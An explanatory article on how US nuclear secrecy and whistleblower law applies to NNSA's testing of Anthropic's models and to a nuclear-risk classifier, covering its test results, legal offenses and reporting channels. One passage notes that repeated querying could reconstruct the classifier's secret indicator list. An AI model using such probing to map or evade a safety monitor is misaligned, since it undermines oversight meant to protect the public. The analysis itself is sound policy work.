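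Whether advice to a developer reveals Restricted Data also depends on how detailed it is. NNSA could tell a company to strengthen its model's refusals on uranium enrichment without revealing anything, because Part 1045 already makes public that parts of this subject are secret. But telling the company to block any answer that mentions a particular temperature would reveal that the temperature matters. Advice broad enough to be safe may be of little use to the company's engineers, which is probably part of why NNSA and Anthropic went on to build a classifier.

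### Which control applies to the list of indicators

Anthropic uses the term "nuclear risk indicators" for the warning signs behind the classifier. If NNSA's list of these indicators is controlled but not classified, at least three legal controls could apply, and it is unclear which one does.

Judging by its name, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is the most obvious category for the indicators. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* traces the category to 1982, when Congress added section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act. Terrorist violence was increasing, and the technology terrorists needed, including public information, was becoming easier to get. That purpose suits the indicators, but an indicator might describe how a person asks questions rather than a weapon or a facility. An indicator that named a declassified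 design feature would fit the category better.

A second control applies to DOE's classification guides. Part 1045 requires agencies to share guides, and unclassified material that contains topics from them, only with people who have a need to know. A guide already lists what is sensitive about nuclear weapons, so NNSA's experts may well have started from one when they wrote their list. If they did, the rule would cover their list even if every line were unclassified. The duty falls on agencies, but a company would normally take it on through a contract or other agreement with NNSA.

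The last possibility is that the list is another kind of controlled unclassified information, and that NNSA and Anthropic have agreed on who may see it. This would be the simplest arrangement for both parties, and it is compatible with either of the others.

An Anthropic spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* that other companies could easily implement the tool, but Anthropic's announcement describes them as doing so in partnership with NNSA. This suggests that each company would get the indicators from NNSA rather than from Anthropic, as one would expect if NNSA limits the list to people with a need to know. It does not show which control NNSA uses. Staff who have the list should ask, because the control determines whether they may forward it to a colleague or store it on an ordinary laptop.

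### What the classifier's test measured

FedScoop reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts. Anthropic's staff could hardly have generated and handled them as they did if NNSA considered them classified. The classifier is probably unclassified too, since it runs on commercial traffic.

NNSA's check of the labels was a limited form of confirmation, because the label "harmful" identifies a question's subject but not its right answer. NNSA would still need to be careful with pairs of prompts. If two questions differed only in the material they mentioned, and NNSA called one harmful and the other benign, the company could infer that the material mattered.

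Someone with unlimited access to the classifier could reconstruct NNSA's list the same way, by submitting thousands of questions and recording which ones it flagged. The classifier may therefore need some of the protection given to the list, even if neither is classified. It is unclear how directly the classifier reflects NNSA's examples. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier, while Anthropic says it built the classifier from the indicators and used the prompts to check it.

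Anthropic reported three results from the test:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts.
- It produced no false positives, meaning that it did not label any harmless prompt as harmful.
- Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that would be 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

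A classifier that wrongly flags none of about 81 harmless prompts could still have a true error rate of up to almost 4%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Real traffic also has a very different mix from the test, with far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. If there were 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and 20 harmful ones, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would produce 1,000 false alarms and about 19 real detections.

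Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a percentage of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and did not know it was running. That is a success, though their prompts probably resemble the test prompts more than a careful attacker's would. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but did not publish detection or false alarm rates for that traffic.

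These figures measure how well the classifier's labels matched the known status of invented exchanges, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. If a user asks for a weapon design, the classifier should flag the conversation whether Claude replies with a correct design, a useless one or a refusal. A classifier can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how much the model knows, so 96.2% is not a safety score, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

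### Whether the tests are security theater

If, as Khlaaf argues, a model without access to nuclear secrets has none to protect, the classifier would also be unnecessary. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf, whose background is in nuclear safety, described Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theater. The criticism dates from around October 2025, when the journalist Matthew Gault published *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

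Her argument depends on Claude having had no access to secrets, but the Department of Energy's own guidance gives reason to doubt this. In its no-comment bulletin, the department tells cleared staff that they are likely to encounter classified information in the open literature, especially online. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on public web pages collected up to May 2025. This does not establish whether the model learned any classified details accurately, or could distinguish them from the many false claims about nuclear weapons online.

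Anthropic's announcement contains an answer to Khlaaf, although it came two months before Gault's article. Anthropic built the classifier to recognize people seeking help with weapons development, and such people are worth noticing even if the model knows nothing useful to them. Outsiders have to infer NNSA's position from its conduct. It spent a year on tests and also worked on the classifier, which suggests it thought current or later models might know something dangerous.

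Khlaaf's charge of theater is stronger when applied to the evidence. Anthropic gets some public credit for having the government test its models, whatever the tests found. The graded transcripts would help settle whether the classifier guards against a large danger or a small one, but they are the records most likely to be Restricted Data. "Theater" is still too strong a word for work that led to a safeguard on a commercial product, but the fact that the tests took place gives outsiders little reason to conclude that Claude is safe.

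### What companies tell the public

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports biological tests in more detail than nuclear ones. For one virology task, it gives a score of 0.79, just below the company's 0.8 threshold for concern, and compares it with the scores of two earlier models. The passage on nuclear and radiological risk is five sentences long and contains no results.

Outsiders have trouble checking other parts of system cards too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because they depended on internal testing methods. It described similar practices across the industry. The reviewers also complained that Anthropic had placed some declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline, which they could see because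 the card included the figures. For a nuclear test, readers get at most the headline, so they can't compare it with the results.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers four categories of catastrophic risk, none of them nuclear. Its table of contents lists one appendix only as "redacted". Since the rest of the report doesn't cover nuclear tests, there is no particular reason to think the appendix does.

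SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, counts a model's expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk if the harm would be large enough. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of such risks when they release a new frontier model. They may make redactions necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law, among other reasons. If they do, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

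The qualification about secrecy matters because a detailed explanation could itself confirm protected information. For example, a company that wrote "We removed a correct description of a weapon component" would reveal that its model had produced one. It could avoid this by writing "We have withheld results that federal law may protect," especially if it used the same sentence for every model. DOE would also have to review any NNSA score that might contain Restricted Data, and it would have no deadline for doing so. Because SB 53 ties publication to the model's release, most companies would probably leave the score out.

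The duty to keep unredacted information also accomplishes less for nuclear tests than for others. A developer can preserve its own biological test results for a state investigator, but it can't preserve NNSA's questions, transcripts and grades if it never received them. It might then have little to give California beyond the "high-level metrics."

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its treatment of redactions is a less settled guide for developers because lawmakers amended the version passed in 2025 to follow California's approach more closely. Developers should therefore work from the amended text rather than summaries of the 2025 bill. Neither state can authorize a company to publish Restricted Data, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

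## Who must protect Restricted Data and what counts as an offense

Some duties to protect Restricted Data apply only to people with clearances or government contracts. Others apply to anyone who has it, even someone who has never dealt with the government. A developer that takes part in NNSA's tests probably employs people with and without such ties to the government, so whether an email is an offense can depend on which employee sends it.

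### Who may have access

Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, bars DOE from giving anyone access to Restricted Data until investigators have reported on the person's character, associations and loyalty, and DOE has decided that access will not endanger the common defense and security. DOE can make an exception only if it finds that doing so is clearly consistent with the national interest. For research arrangements and some other contracts, the company must also promise in writing to keep Restricted Data from anyone who has not passed this check.

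DOE may rely on another agency's investigation if that agency has already granted the person a clearance. An engineer with a Pentagon clearance may therefore get a DOE clearance faster, but DOE still has to make its own decision.

The Act requires DOE to match its investigations to the kind of work and the importance of the data. DOE grants two clearances, which it calls access authorizations. A Q clearance covers Restricted Data at every level up to Top Secret. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, but it also covers Formerly Restricted Data and national security information up to Secret. An employee who will read graded answers about weapon design would normally need a Q clearance. Clearances usually go only to US citizens, which rules out many people who work for AI companies.

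Section 143 gives the armed forces a separate route to Restricted Data. According to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* (2021), DOE may let its own staff and its contractors' staff share Restricted Data with military personnel, Defense Department employees and defense contractors' employees if the head of their agency certifies that they need it for their duties. A developer's engineer on a Pentagon project might therefore see Restricted Data lawfully without a Q clearance, but could not pass it to a colleague on the NNSA test unless that colleague was also authorized.

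Sharing Restricted Data with another country requires the president's authorization and a formal agreement for cooperation. A foreign government's AI testers therefore have no right to see NNSA's graded transcripts, even if they have tested the same model.

### What a company needs

A company that wants to keep classified material on its own premises needs a facility clearance, a government finding that the company can be trusted with secrets. Officials examine foreign ownership, control or influence, and the company's senior managers usually need personal clearances. A developer with large foreign investors might find it harder to get a facility clearance than to get clearances for a few engineers. If NNSA keeps the questions and answers on its own systems and sends the company only unclassified metrics, the company may not need a facility clearance.

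DOE also issues access permits, but they would do little for a developer that wants to see secret data without working for the government. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* limits them to civil uses of atomic energy and excludes Top Secret information and everything about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons. Even with a permit, each employee who sees the data needs a clearance.

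Even for civil subjects, the conditions suit nuclear companies better than AI companies. An applicant for data on uranium enrichment must show that it could take a significant part in building or running an enrichment or equipment plant, that it could use centrifuges in its business, or that it is supplying substantial scientific or engineering services to a company that qualifies. An AI developer that only wanted to check its model's answers about centrifuges would probably need a waiver from DOE. Foreign corporations cannot apply. Permits for the more detailed enrichment data cost $25,000 and require quarterly reports to DOE.

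Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, permit holders may let someone see the data only if that person has a reason connected to their duties and either a DOE clearance or certification through the Defense Department or NASA.

### The criminal offenses

The four offenses in Sections 224 to 227 of the Act are communicating Restricted Data, acquiring it, tampering with it, and disclosure of it by government or contractor personnel. One of these offenses has two grades. The table gives the U.S. Code penalties for all four.

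| Section | Who can commit it | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty in the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Anyone who has Restricted Data or access to it, lawfully or not | Communicating it to anyone, or attempting or conspiring to | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 224(b) | The same | The same | Reason to believe the data will be used to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
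| 225 | Anyone | Acquiring Restricted Data, or attempting or conspiring to | Intent, as in 224(a) | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 226 | Anyone | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying Restricted Data documents used in certain nuclear work, mostly government work | Intent, as in 224(a) | Life in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| 227 | Current and former government employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowingly communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Knowledge of, or reason to believe, both that the data is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized | A $12,500 fine and no prison term |

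A court could impose higher fines for some of these offenses. A general federal sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, allows a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual convicted of a felony, unless the law that creates the offense exempts it. Congress wrote such an exemption into a neighboring section of the Act but not into sections 224 to 226. An offense without a prison term, such as the one in section 227, is an infraction, the lowest class of federal offense, so the maximum fine under that section is normally $12,500.

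Older summaries may give the wrong fine for section 224(b). Congress raised it from $10,000 to $500,000 in 1999, then lowered it to $50,000 in 2000 and backdated the change, apparently to correct a mistake.

### Intent and reason to believe

The three offenses that require intent are aimed at spies and saboteurs. An engineer who reads Restricted Data by accident does not violate section 225, because she did not intend to harm the United States or help another country. A manager who deletes a test transcript to save the company from embarrassment does not violate section 226, though he may break other laws on destroying evidence or government records.

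Section 224(b) is more worrying for an honest person, because it requires only reason to believe that the data will be used for harm. Congress wrote "will be utilized", not "could be", so a vague worry about misuse should not be enough. But anyone who publishes an accurate weapon design may have reason to believe that a hostile government will use it.

The court in *United States v. Progressive* made this element easy to satisfy. According to Zhang and Henderson, Judge Warren treated the publisher's reason to believe as established once the government showed that the information could do harm. They argue that a court could treat an AI developer the same way, particularly one that had already warned about such risks. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed models were "substantially closer" to posing real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks than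 a year earlier.

This argument is weaker in a criminal trial than in a request for an injunction, because prosecutors would have to prove the developer's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. A general forecast about future models is poor evidence of what a company knew about one reply. Treating published warnings as evidence of guilt would also discourage developers from publishing them. If NNSA privately told a developer that its model gives accurate answers about weapons, that would be much stronger evidence. A developer that asks for a test may therefore take on more legal risk than one that never asks, unless it acts on the result.

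### The offense for insiders

A person can violate Section 227 without causing or expecting harm. For example, a laboratory employee can violate it by confirming a secret detail to an uncleared friend, even if both are loyal and the friend soon forgets the conversation. The text provides no defense for good motives, such as warning the public about a dangerous model.

Section 227 covers more people than its purpose suggests. It applies to employees of any contractor "of an agency of the United States", even if the contract doesn't concern nuclear work and the employee has no clearance. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all had Pentagon deals, so read literally, the section covers all their current and former employees. A court might limit it to people who received Restricted Data through government work, but the text has no such limit.

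A person outside all these groups can still be guilty of conspiracy under section 227, because its conspiracy provision applies to "whoever" conspires to communicate or receive the data. That could include a journalist who agrees with a laboratory employee on a plan to pass her a graded transcript, but simply opening an unexpected envelope that contains one involves no agreement.

Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 224 to 226. The Act sets no limit for section 227, so the general federal limit of five years should apply. Prosecutors also needed the Attorney General's express direction to bring charges under sections 224 to 226 until Congress removed that requirement in 1990, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

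Section 223 of the Act also makes it a crime to willfully violate certain regulations, including those that protect Restricted Data received in authorized work. The normal maximum sentence is two years in prison. A cleared employee who knowingly copied graded answers to a personal laptop could face this charge even if they never showed the answers to anyone.

### The Espionage Act and other consequences

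Under section 231 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Act's offenses do not displace other laws. The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information "relating to the national defense." A person who willfully gives such information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison if they have reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Passing it to a foreign government carries much heavier penalties. The Espionage Act also punishes losing such information through gross negligence.

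The Espionage Act applies more clearly to a leaked government document than to a chatbot's answer. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft that he compiled from public sources. Courts have generally applied the Act only to information the government kept secret. A company whose model worked out an answer from textbooks could rely on those rulings, but the definition of Restricted Data has no exception for open sources.

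The government can also act before anyone publishes anything. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, if DOE judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court to order that person to stop. The government can do this without first obtaining a conviction, even against people with no contract or clearance. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

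An official warning would make it harder for a developer to deny that it had reason to believe its service was giving out Restricted Data. But DOE could send a letter identifying which of the service's replies were correct only to a cleared person at the developer, and after a vaguer warning the developer could still dispute what it knew.

For a company working with DOE, a fine is a more realistic threat than prosecution. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil monetary penalties for violations of Department of Energy regulations*, DOE can fine any company with a DOE "contract or agreement" for breaking its rules on protecting Restricted Data. The company is liable for its employees' violations, and subcontractors are liable too. The provision doesn't require intent, so an employee's careless email could be enough. The statute caps fines at $100,000 per violation, but DOE adjusts the cap for inflation,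 and it was $152,998 in the January 2025 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*.

Anthropic and NNSA have not published the terms of their partnership, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is an agreement of this kind. The word "agreement" can cover much more than a procurement contract. The U.S. Code caps some contractors' total fines in a year at the fees DOE pays them that year. An unpaid developer that tested its model with NNSA could owe no fines if it qualified for this cap, but it might not qualify.

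Under a proposal the Department of Energy published in May 2026, its procedural rules for these fines would expire after one year, and its rules on access permits and on permit holders' protection of Restricted Data would expire after five. Congress's authorization of the fines would remain even if the procedures expired.

Losing a clearance may hurt an employee more than a fine would, because a weapons specialist cannot do the job without one. DOE can suspend a clearance on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, and courts rarely question an agency's judgment about whom to trust with secrets.

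### What a nondisclosure agreement adds

People who receive a clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, before they see classified information. The agreement covers information classified by statute as well as by executive order, so it applies to Restricted Data. It still binds them after they leave the job, unless the government releases them in writing.

The agreement adds duties that do not appear in the criminal statutes. Employees must check that a recipient is authorized before sharing classified information. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an authorized official before disclosing it to anyone not cleared to receive it. They must return classified material when asked. Even if prosecutors never bring charges, the government can sue for an injunction to stop a disclosure and can claim any money the person earns from it, such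 as a book advance.

Standard Form 312 also contains a paragraph that protects whistleblowers. Federal law requires this wording in the government's nondisclosure agreements, which must state that they do not "supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" employees' existing rights and duties concerning:

- classified information
- communications to Congress
- reports of wrongdoing to an inspector general
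- any other whistleblower protection

The paragraph preserves rights that other laws create, but it does not authorize anyone to receive Restricted Data. An employee who reads "communications to Congress" as permission to email a graded transcript to a congressional office would be making a serious mistake, because the law that controls the data applies along with the law that protects the report.

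Federal procurement rules bar contractors from using their own confidentiality agreements to stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to government investigators. Some research agreements fall outside these rules, so employees cannot assume that everything they sign includes the wording these rules require. An AI company cannot authorize its staff to share Restricted Data by releasing them from its own confidentiality agreement.

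### Four people who see the same answer

Imagine that a model gives an accurate description of a secret weapon component, and four people or companies come into contact with it.

Suppose a cleared employee of an AI developer reads a model's graded answer about a weapon component at a national laboratory. Her access is lawful if DOE has authorized her to see the material and she needs it for her work. If she tells an uncleared colleague that the model got the component right, she probably violates section 227, because she knows that the grade is based on secret data and that her colleague is not authorized. She also breaks her nondisclosure agreement and exposes her employer to a fine if it has an agreement with DOE. She could tell the same colleague that she needs to speak to the security officer, because that reveals nothing about the weapon.

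An uncleared engineer finds a similar answer, which nobody has graded, in the ordinary logs of a public service. Reading it is not an offense under sections 224 to 227. He has signed no government agreement and probably cannot tell whether the answer is correct. He has less legal protection if he passes it on, especially if he has good reason to think it is real. If he asks a former weapons designer to confirm it, he may be asking the designer to commit an offense, and their agreement to do so could be a conspiracy. He would do better to stop copying the text and ask his company for someone who can contact DOE.

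His manager forwards the answer to 30 people with the subject line "This looks like real weapons data." Forwarding is a communication, so his liability depends on his state of mind. He has little reason to believe that colleagues who want to fix the model will use the answer against the United States, so section 224(b) fits poorly. Section 227 fits better if the company is a federal contractor. His subject line is evidence that he had reason to believe the text was Restricted Data, and he knows that his colleagues have no clearances. He could argue that private information is not Restricted Data until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy signs a decision, but that reading of the rules is untested. Sending the email to one person instead of 30 would limit the damage but not change the elements of the offense.

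When a developer's public service gives a customer an answer containing Restricted Data, this is an offense only if somebody "communicates" the data, and the Act has no rule for machines that write their own text. The model is not a person and cannot commit a crime. The customer has received the data but not communicated it, and receiving it is an offense only with intent to harm the United States or help another country. If the customer posts the answer online, the customer communicates the data.

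That leaves the developer, which owns or rents the computers that sent the text, chose to offer the service, and could have filtered the reply. "Whoever" in a federal statute normally includes companies. Section 224 covers anyone with "control over" information involving Restricted Data, and a company arguably controls text on its own servers, even if only for the moment before the customer sees it. The section also lists a "model" among the things that can contain Restricted Data, but in 1954 Congress surely meant something like a scale model of a device, so the word would be of little help to a prosecutor.

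The developer probably communicates the text but commits no crime, because it doesn't know what the reply contained. A chatbot can supply facts that its user lacks, which weakens the argument that a customer uses it much as a writer uses a word processor. Mark and Scher take a view similar to that argument, treating text that people create with a language model as the people's own speech. Section 224(b) would require the developer to have reason to believe that the data would be used for harm, and section 227 would require reason to believe that it was Restricted Data. The developer would rarely meet either requirement if the reply was automatic and no employee had read it.

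This defense weakens once the company learns of the problem. If NNSA reports that the model reliably gives accurate answers about weapon components and the company keeps offering it unchanged, a court might no longer see the next answer as an accident. A company that published the model's weights after such a warning would have an even weaker defense.

### How rarely prosecutors use these sections

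Public prosecutions under these sections are rare, and the best-known cases involve people who had access to secrets through their work. In 1999 the government charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to a single Espionage Act count. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in 2013 after offering help with nuclear weapons to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He was sentenced to five years in prison. In 2022 Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, was sentenced to about 19 years and his wife Diana to about 22 years for conspiring to sell Restricted Data about submarine reactors.

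No public prosecution appears to have involved information that a private person worked out from open sources, or text that an AI model wrote. *Progressive*, the closest case, was a civil suit. Prosecutors have practical reasons for caution, because proving that information is Restricted Data can confirm to the defendant, and perhaps to the public, that it is accurate. The Espionage Act also covers many of the same leaks without requiring prosecutors to prove that the information is Restricted Data.

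## Who may receive a concern and who is protected for raising it

An employee who wants to report a problem with a nuclear-risk test needs to know whether the recipient may have the information and whether the law forbids her employer to punish her for reporting it. The answers often differ. A laboratory physicist can tell a congressional auditor that a test was badly run and have strong job protection, but the auditor may have no right to see the transcripts that prove it. An uncleared engineer at an AI company can lawfully take a suspicious chatbot reply to DOE's Inspector General, but he may have no federal protection if the company fires him for it.

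### Who may have the data

Restricted Data may go only to authorized recipients. Nearly all whistleblower laws leave that rule unchanged and govern only how employers may respond when someone raises a concern.

The DOE Inspector General, who investigates the department and its contractors independently of their managers, is the safest recipient in most cases. Staff in DOE's defense work may also take classified evidence of wrongdoing to the other recipients listed in the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*. These include the FBI, members of certain congressional committees, those committees' cleared staff, and any other part of the government that the Secretary of Energy has designated.

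A person in a listed office may still lack the right clearance. The Department of Energy's *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001), which became Part 1044 of its regulations, therefore requires the employee to ask the Inspector General whether that person may receive the information. For example, someone answering a hotline may be able to take a name and phone number but not a description of a weapon component.

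DOE's Office of Classification can also see the data, because it decides what is classified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Do you have to submit the documents for classification review* (2014), the Inspector General sends an employee's documents to that office for a ruling. But the office is not on the statute's list unless the Secretary has designated it, and its job does not include judging whether a test was honest.

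NNSA's security officers and the managers of the testing program can receive the data if they have the right clearance and need it for their work. A manager of an unrelated weapons program doesn't need it, however senior she is.

In Congress, the list covers members of committees with "primary responsibility" for overseeing the part of government concerned, but it does not name the committees. For NNSA they almost certainly include the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which receive an annual report on retaliation cases under the program. Congressional staff may receive a concern only if they work for such a committee and are cleared for the type of information disclosed. An employee who calls her own representative's office will therefore probably not reach anyone allowed to hear the details.

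Members of Congress do not go through clearance investigations, and the statute does not require them to. Part 1044 also lists them as recipients, but elsewhere it requires employees to disclose information only to people with a clearance and a need to know. DOE almost certainly did not mean to exclude the members it listed, but the conflict is a good reason to get the Inspector General's answer before disclosing anything to a member.

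The executive branch has also disputed how far Congress can go in letting employees bring it classified information. In 1998 a Senate bill would have required the president to tell employees that they could lawfully give Congress classified evidence of misconduct. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* argued that the bill violated the separation of powers. Congress created DOE's program the following year anyway. The objection is weaker for Restricted Data because Congress created that category, but a president could still claim constitutional authority over nuclear secrets.

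A company with a facility clearance has a cleared security officer, who can usually discuss classified material that the company lawfully holds. A developer whose cleared engineers work only at a laboratory may have no such officer, or may have one whose clearance comes from the Pentagon and does not extend to NNSA's test. Any security officer can take a report that a spill may have happened, as long as the report leaves out the data.

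State attorneys general, private lawyers and journalists are not authorized recipients. Legal privilege keeps a client's conversation with her lawyer confidential, but it does not give the lawyer a clearance or a need to know. DOE can clear a lawyer for a particular case. Until it does, the client can discuss her job, her treatment and any unclassified facts, but not the graded answers.

### DOE's program for classified disclosures

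Only one of the laws that protect DOE and contractor staff was written specifically for classified nuclear work. Congress passed it in 1999 as section 3164 of a defense bill, and its citation has changed several times. According to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 7239*, that number is now obsolete, as is 50 U.S.C. 2702, used in an earlier edition of the U.S. Code. Since December 2025 the law has been 10 U.S.C. 6242, with the same wording. DOE's regulation still cites section 3164, so a laboratory's training material may use any of these four citations.

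The program covers employees of DOE and its contractors who are "engaged in the defense activities of the Department". To qualify, an employee must follow the Inspector General's guidance on security and disclose the information only to someone on the list. She must also reasonably believe that it gives direct and specific evidence of one of the following:

- a violation of law or federal regulation
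- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- a false statement to Congress on an issue of material fact

Danger to the public is missing from this list, although other whistleblower laws include it. Suppose a tester believes that a model now on sale gives accurate help with weapons, but nobody has broken a rule or managed the test badly. Her concern is very serious, but it doesn't clearly fit the list, so she would have to argue that ignoring the result was gross mismanagement. A false claim to a congressional committee that NNSA had finished testing before the model's release would fit easily. A company's misleading statement to the public would fit only if it broke a law.

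The statute requires the employee to get the Inspector General's help before she makes the disclosure. If she goes straight to a committee member, she may lose her protection even though the member was entitled to the information.

An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the director of DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, who must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous. If the Secretary finds retaliation, he or she must act to correct it, and can order a contractor to do so and sue one that refuses. The statute gives the employee no right to sue. This is a weakness because the Secretary runs the department whose conduct may be in question.

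Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the purpose and scope of this part?*, the program is not subject to the limits in the Whistleblower Protection Act, so an employee who follows the procedure doesn't lose protection merely because the information is secret. This is an advantage over ordinary whistleblower law for federal employees.

### NNSA employees and the air marshal case

NNSA staff are federal employees, so 5 U.S.C. 2302 also protects them. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers* traces this protection to the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. Congress strengthened it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 but kept an exemption for national security information.

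Section 2302 protects an employee's disclosure to anyone, including a reporter, if the employee reasonably believes that it shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee has no protection if the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law", or if an executive order specifically requires secrecy in the interest of national defense or foreign affairs.

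Those exceptions do not apply to a disclosure made to an agency's inspector general, to an employee whom the agency head has designated, or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. *House Report 115-342* calls the result a "dual system". For an NNSA tester with classified evidence, the Inspector General is a better choice than the Special Counsel, whose staff may not have a DOE clearance. The tester's legal protection for disclosing to them does not give them that clearance.

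The Supreme Court interpreted "specifically prohibited by law" in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003, days after a briefing about a hijacking plot, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) texted Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal in Las Vegas, that it was canceling overnight missions. A supervisor told him this was to save money on hotels, and an agent in the department's inspector general's office told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter. Members of Congress objected when the story appeared, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours. MacLean admitted he was the source during an investigation that followed his appearance on a television news program in September 2004. The TSA fired him in April 2006 for disclosing "sensitive security information", which its regulations protected but which was not classified.

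The government argued that those regulations counted as law, but the Court disagreed by seven votes to two, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in section 2302 but only "law" in this exception, so regulations did not count. Otherwise an agency could escape the statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The government also pointed to the statute behind the regulations, but that statute only authorized the TSA to prohibit disclosures and left it to decide which ones. In *Supreme Court Decision in DHS v. MacLean Upholds Whistleblower Protections* (2015), the Office of Special Counsel welcomed the ruling as support for employees who warn the public about safety.

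Someone who discloses Restricted Data to the press cannot rely on *MacLean*. Section 227 of the Atomic Energy Act is very probably a specific prohibition by law, because it is a statute and it forbids government employees to communicate a defined type of information to unauthorized people. National security information falls under the other exception, for information that an executive order requires to be kept secret.

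The ruling helps employees who disclose facts that are only embarrassing. Suppose an NNSA employee tells a newspaper that the agency tested a model only after the public had been using it for five months. If that fact is unclassified and she reasonably believes it shows gross mismanagement, section 2302 may protect her even if a DOE rule forbids staff to talk to reporters.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is a harder case. Section 148 of the Act resembles the TSA's statute in directing the Secretary to issue regulations against spreading this information, but it is more specific because it also describes the kinds of information it covers and sets penalties. No court appears to have decided whether section 148 is a prohibition by law, so an employee would be taking a risk by relying on whistleblower protection to disclose such information. The Supreme Court decided MacLean's case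 almost nine years after he was fired, and even then the case had to go back for a ruling on whether his disclosure met the whistleblower statute's other requirements.

A later amendment to section 2302 also protects disclosures of classified information to Congress if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. DOE as a whole is not an intelligence agency, so NNSA's information could qualify. But Restricted Data is secret by statute, not because an agency head classified it, so the amendment may not cover it.

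### Employees of laboratory contractors

Most testers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so section 2302 does not cover them. They have DOE's program for classified disclosures and three other protections.

Part 708 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers contractor employees whose work directly relates to activities at a DOE site. They may report substantial violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public, fraud and gross mismanagement. They may report these to their employer, a higher contractor, a DOE official, a member of Congress or another official who oversees the site. The definition of a DOE official includes anyone who manages a program or enforces rules on the subject of the contract, so an NNSA test manager should qualify.

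Part 708 bars any complaint based on facts in which the employee improperly disclosed Restricted Data or other classified information. A physicist could therefore lose a sound complaint about a bad test by emailing a transcript that contains such information. This could happen even if she sent it to a member of Congress, because Part 708 allows her to tell Congress about her concern but does not authorize her to send the data.

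The U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5851, protects employees who report violations of the Atomic Energy Act to their employers. Congress probably had reactor safety in mind, but the rules on Restricted Data are in the same Act. On a literal reading, a tester who tells her laboratory that colleagues are passing graded answers to engineers without clearances is reporting such a violation.

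The same section protects an employee who refuses to take part in a practice that the Act makes unlawful, if she has told her employer why it is illegal. This is more useful in secrecy cases than the right to refuse work in Part 708, which covers only breaches of health or safety law or a reasonable fear of serious injury. A tester whose manager told her to send transcripts over an ordinary network could refuse and rely on section 5851.

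An employee who faces retaliation for raising a concern must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department has not issued a final decision after a year, and the delay is not due to her bad faith, she can sue in federal court. This protection does not cover an employee who deliberately violates the Act without her employer's direction.

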